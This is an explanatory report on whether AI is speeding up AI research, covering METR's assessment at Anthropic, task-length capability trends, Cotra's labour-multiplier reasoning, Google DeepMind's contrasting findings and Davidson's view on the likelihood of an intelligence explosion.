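Progress is much faster where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has since reached up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures how much work a model can do in one attempt, not how well the model chooses which work to do.

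### Is AI speeding up AI?

The claim that AI can speed up its own improvement can now be tested, because AI companies use their own models for research. Over 11 weeks in 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

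The twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump instead of a faster trend. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

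If progress has doubled, AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better software and through more computing. If each normally supplies half the progress, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
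2. Better software requires both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows as the square root of labour, so three times the output takes nine times the labour.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement further.

Cotra allows for software progress at two to three times the old rate. Progress grows with the square root of labour, so this implies a 4- to 9-fold gain in labour, and perhaps about 10-fold after the last step. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold. Such a large gain in labour yields only a modest gain in progress because AI researchers, like human ones, have to wait for experiments.

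Faster coding alone can speed up research only to a limited extent. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a reader calculated that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output. The same discussion describes product developers who can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

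By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment. Within two months, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He may have meant faster releases rather than a steeper trend, or the situation may have changed. Neither statement came with an outside audit.

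In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who studies how AI progress might accelerate, breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The doubling at Anthropic also refutes the strictest claims that a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent any speed-up, though the shortage could still become serious later. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which happened to yield large gains for little effort. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but "far from inevitable", because nobody yet knows whether the loop would keep accelerating if computing supply stayed fixed.
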